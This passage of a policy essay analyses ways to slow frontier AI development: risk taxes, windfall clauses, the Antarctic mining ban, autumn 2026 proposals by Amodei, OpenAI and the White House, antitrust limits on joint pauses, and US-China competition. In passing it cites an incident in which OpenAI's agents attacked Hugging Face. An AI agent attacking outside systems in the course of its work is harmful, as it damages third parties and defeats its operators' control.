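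A tax on risk works even if no one could pay damages afterwards. In Tan's example, a fee of 8 at deployment deters a player as much as a one-in-ten chance of owing 80. But the rate is hard to set. If each life is worth $10 million, the tax on a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would be $80 billion, about what Anthropic raised in its public offering. The tax on a one-in-a-thousand chance would be $80 trillion, which amounts to a ban. Experts disagree about the risk by a factor of thousands, so the tax could be trivial or prohibitive. A government could instead tax something it can measure, such as the computing power used in training, but a careful developer would then pay the same rate as a careless one.

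### Making the prize smaller

A *windfall clause* is a promise by AI developers to give away much of any extraordinarily large profits. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, mainly for the sake of fairness. Bova and colleagues added it to Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which companies cut corners because they dislike losing. The winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and companies regard that donation as w times as bad as a disaster. The clause then multiplies the enmity between them by

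(1 − τ)/(1 − τw)

Suppose five companies know one another's capabilities, enmity is 1 and μ is 2. Without a clause, the chance of disaster is 67%. If the winner gives half the prize to causes that every company values half as much as its own profits, the chance falls to 54%. Each company's expected payoff also more than doubles, because the losers get something they value and a disaster is less likely.

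The formula also shows a weakness when companies don't care where the money goes, because w is then 1 and the enmity does not change. A company that wanted only profit would race just as hard for the half it could keep. Paying the losers directly would solve this, but an agreement among competitors to share profits looks very much like a cartel.

Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor has signed, so that nobody loses by signing first. In their model, companies rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead, and they are more willing to join when the race is more dangerous. But the temptation to break the promise is greatest after a company has won, when owning a transformative AI might make it powerful enough to disrupt any lawsuit to enforce the clause. A windfall clause also doesn't cover ordinary profits, and in the RAND model fairly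 modest income along the way was enough to undo restraint.

### Agreeing before anyone knows the value

Countries can promise restraint more easily when they don't know how much profit they would give up. In the 1980s the countries that govern Antarctica spent six years negotiating a treaty to regulate mining there, although nobody had found a deposit worth extracting. They adopted it in 1988. The following year a ship spilled oil off the Antarctic Peninsula, the *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska, and Australia and France refused to join the treaty. It required every country that claims Antarctic territory to join, so it never took effect.

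The Madrid Protocol, adopted in 1991 in place of a convention that would have regulated mining in Antarctica, bans all mineral activity there except scientific research. A ban has an advantage over regulation here because rules for mining would have encouraged companies to explore, and any company that found minerals would have had a reason to lobby for weaker rules.

The mining ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048. The countries with a vote on Antarctic matters can change it at any time if they all agree. From 2048, any one of them can call a review conference, which can adopt a change by a majority that includes three-quarters of the 26 countries that had a vote in 1991. The change takes effect only if three-quarters of the voting countries ratify it, including all 26. The ban must also stay until binding rules on mining are in force. A country can leave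 the agreement only if a change the conference adopted is still not in force after three years, and its exit takes effect two years after it gives notice.

A valuable discovery could therefore end the agreement, but only slowly, and the other members would see it happening. Nobody knows whether the ban would survive such a discovery, because Antarctic minerals are still too expensive to extract and members have never had a large profit to gain by ending it.

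It is too late to make such an agreement about AI in general, because companies already earn billions from it. An agreement may still be possible for kinds of AI that nobody sells yet, such as a system that designs its successors without human help. But Amodei says AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has already made progress drastically faster, so companies may soon know what such a system is worth.

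### Changing what others do

Any one party can block a pledge that takes effect only when everyone has signed, as Australia and France did with the Antarctic mining treaty. If ten parties each have an independent 90% chance of joining, there is a 35% chance that all ten will join but a 74% chance that at least nine will, so requiring only nine makes the pledge much more likely to take effect. However, the party that stays out may well be the one that profits most from the danger.

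Trade penalties can make staying out of an agreement expensive, as they did under the Montreal Protocol. For AI, the obvious equivalent is to withhold advanced chips, which few companies can make. Such a penalty gives a country a reason to join only if joining would end the penalty. If the restrictions stay regardless, they may slow the country's AI development, but they also encourage it to make its own chips.

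Verification reassures each party that the others are keeping their promises. It matters a great deal for AI, because companies could race in secret with unreleased models. But inspectors need access to trade secrets, and they are useful only if they are competent and independent of the company they inspect.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

Most recent proposals for AI try to change what each developer can expect from its rivals. The table shows whom they bind, what would be checked, and how they fit with American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

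| Proposal | Whom it binds | What somebody checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's first step: outside evaluators inside each company | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | Safety practices, incidents and training methods | Low if each company decides alone |
| Amodei's second step: companies in democracies agree on standards and speed | Nobody yet | Whether companies keep to the limits | High without legal protection |
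| Amodei's principles for legislation | All frontier developers in the US, if Congress adopts them | Risk assessments, tests and the pace of development | Very low, because companies would be obeying a law |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Nobody yet | How capable models are and whether safeguards are adequate | High if companies agree on limits privately |
| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Internal controls | Probably low, because audits do not restrict output |
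| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developers in the US, if Congress passes it | Whether a system has forbidden traits | Very low, because companies would be obeying a law |
| Talks between the US and China | Neither country to any published limit | Nothing made public | Governments' own agreements are not the target of this law |

Amodei published his three-step plan on 12 September, citing the speed of recent progress and the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. His third step is to seek coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as their actions can be verified.

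The heads of the main rival companies supported Dario Amodei's call to slow down within nine hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk wrote "Dario is right", Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Only Altman is known to have matched a specific commitment that day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators.

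In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin describes Anthropic and OpenAI as being in a kind of prisoner's dilemma, since neither wants to slow down without some assurance about the other. But a company that would slow down if it could trust its rival is in an assurance game. If that describes these two, evaluators could do a lot of good just by showing each company what the other is doing.

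In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be independent and asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn similar salaries from the industry's funders would depend on the industry, and that those who earn a fifth as much would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf says banks accept supervisors because the law requires it. He thinks the evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

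This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators but a weaker one to evaluators in general. A public agency could choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all the companies. Amodei also wants governments to require evaluators, one of five principles for legislation that he proposed on 30 November. The other four are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas.

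On the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. A week earlier, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) had reported that the limits might depend partly on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and is lower for better models. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

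Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a limit that moves can still delay a company if someone outside the company decides when to move it. The choice of perplexity as the measure is a more practical problem. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could stay within the limit while using other kinds of training to make its model more dangerous.

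Governments have so far preferred less restrictive measures. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

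The Accord has become somewhat more concrete since then. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* says the White House was considering whether to give the Accord legal force. Even if the Accord had legal force, an audit could confirm that a company follows its own procedures without slowing the company down.

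The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September is much stricter. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Developers in the United States could no longer profit from building the banned systems, but an article in *Reason* magazine objects that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. This would preserve more of AI's benefits, but officials would have to decide how much a company may use AI to build its next model.

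Neither Congress nor an American company can bind Chinese developers. After a summit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. According to Voice of America, the US Treasury Secretary said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding during an accident, but it would not let either country check whether the other is slowing down.

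### What antitrust law allows

Companies that agree to slow down together may be breaking the law. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that American courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But courts ordinarily condemn agreements to restrict output, whatever the justification, and a joint pause is an agreement not to develop or release products.

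The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it makes no agreement. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor, which tests their models and triggers the pauses, are easier to defend than a formal pact, though one company's failed test could still restrict another's output. A formal pact is the riskiest. Felstead observes that the features that would make it work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove an illegal agreement.

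Safety may not be a valid defence under US antitrust law. An engineering association banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the law's basic policy. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company could spend years in litigation before finding out, and might then owe triple damages.

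The first lawsuit came six days after Amodei's essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged harm to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs rely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, while Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the antitrust risk. Their case may fail, but it gives company lawyers a good reason to discourage even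 frank public discussion.

Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad one. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a more modest bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would protect companies when they share information about threats, which would help them respond to attacks but would not let them agree on a slower pace.

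Many antitrust experts would prefer official guidance to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most members of an expert panel opposed an exemption, and one said that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested that companies ask the Justice Department or the FTC for an opinion on a specific plan. The two agencies are already revising their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks the companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests, and in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* he points to several existing routes for joint safety work.

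A law that required all developers to slow down would be better than an antitrust exemption. Felstead notes that companies obeying a binding law are plainly not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. It would also bind a careless company that refused to join a voluntary pact, and let elected representatives, not chief executives, set the pace. Felstead considers such a law the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term.

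### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Critics of the pacing proposals suspect the leading companies want to keep competitors out. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company will revise them if they hinder it. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, notes that the big American companies are warning about risk just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar charge about Amodei's earlier warnings.

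The Chinese state newspaper Global Times makes the argument in most detail. In its *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), Liu Dian of Fudan University says that established companies can absorb the cost of tests and audits while newcomers would struggle. Although the newspaper is owned by a rival government and has its own interest in the dispute, simple arithmetic supports this claim. A $50 million compliance bill would take half the revenue of a company that earned $100 million a year, but less than 0.1% of Anthropic's.

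Lawmakers can deal with much of this problem by exempting small developers, as SB 53 and RAISE already do. The effect of a speed limit depends on how they write it. Suppose the leader has a capability of 100 and its rival 80. A cap of 110 would let the rival catch up completely, so it would hurt the leader most. If the law instead limited progress to 10% a year, the rival could catch up only if the leader advanced more slowly than the law allowed. That limit would protect incumbents unless it applied only to the most advanced models. Amodei's plan includes limits on the rate of progress, so that part deserves particular scrutiny.

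Companies' motives are a poor guide to whether a rule is good. DuPont expected to make money from replacing CFCs, but the ozone treaty still protected everyone. Critics can reasonably ask companies to accept some of the burden before a law forces them to. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, told OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, or people would know that their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture". Global Times made a similar complaint in September, citing a report that Anthropic had not slowed its own work. Anthropic's delay in November partly addresses both complaints, though six weeks is much less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

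Karpf would rather rely on regulators than on the companies' proposals. He cites Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, who says the agency could already do much more to hold companies responsible for the harm their products cause. That would avoid letting the industry write its own rules. However, such enforcement, like liability, usually follows an injury, so it could come too late if the first serious accident is the catastrophe itself.

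### Rivals abroad and the cost of delay

Sacks also objects that an American regulator would create long queues for testing and put the country at a disadvantage to China, which would not adopt the same rules. Fortune (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. That answers his general complaint about regulation better than his complaint about China, because a country can tolerate being second in aviation, but Sacks and Amodei both think that being second in AI would be dangerous.

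Amodei accepts that the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down alone. However they slow down, they can't gain more time for safety research than the length of their lead. Suppose they are six months ahead and cut their speed by half while China continues at full speed. China catches up after a year, by which time the democracies have made six months of progress instead of twelve, so they have gained six months. If they stopped completely, China would catch up in six months, and they would again have gained six.

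This is why Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips, which could lengthen the lead. If the lead is shorter than the year or two he wants, the rest of that time has to come from an agreement with China. But the controls may make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times see combining safety limits with export controls as an attempt to lock in American dominance. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, asked about Amodei's argument, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper AI governance. The United States could offer to relax some controls in return for limits that it can verify. That would give China a reason to accept the limits, but it would shorten the American lead if China cheated.

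The objection that people will die because of a delay deserves the most sympathy. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI would have saved everyone who died during a year's delay, the delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by almost 0.8 percentage points to prevent as many expected deaths as it causes, twice the reduction calculated earlier for a six-month pause. If AI would have saved only a tenth of those people, a reduction of 0.08 points is enough. Both figures count only people alive today.

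Pacing also delays AI's benefits less than a full pause of the same length. Developing AI at half speed for two years delays them by one year, and doctors can keep using existing models in the meantime. A new drug also has to pass trials and win approval, and governments could recover some of the lost time there. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the US Food and Drug Administration to approve drugs discovered by AI more quickly. A reform that shortened approval by a year would offset a year's delay in developing the AI, at least for the patients who needed those drugs.
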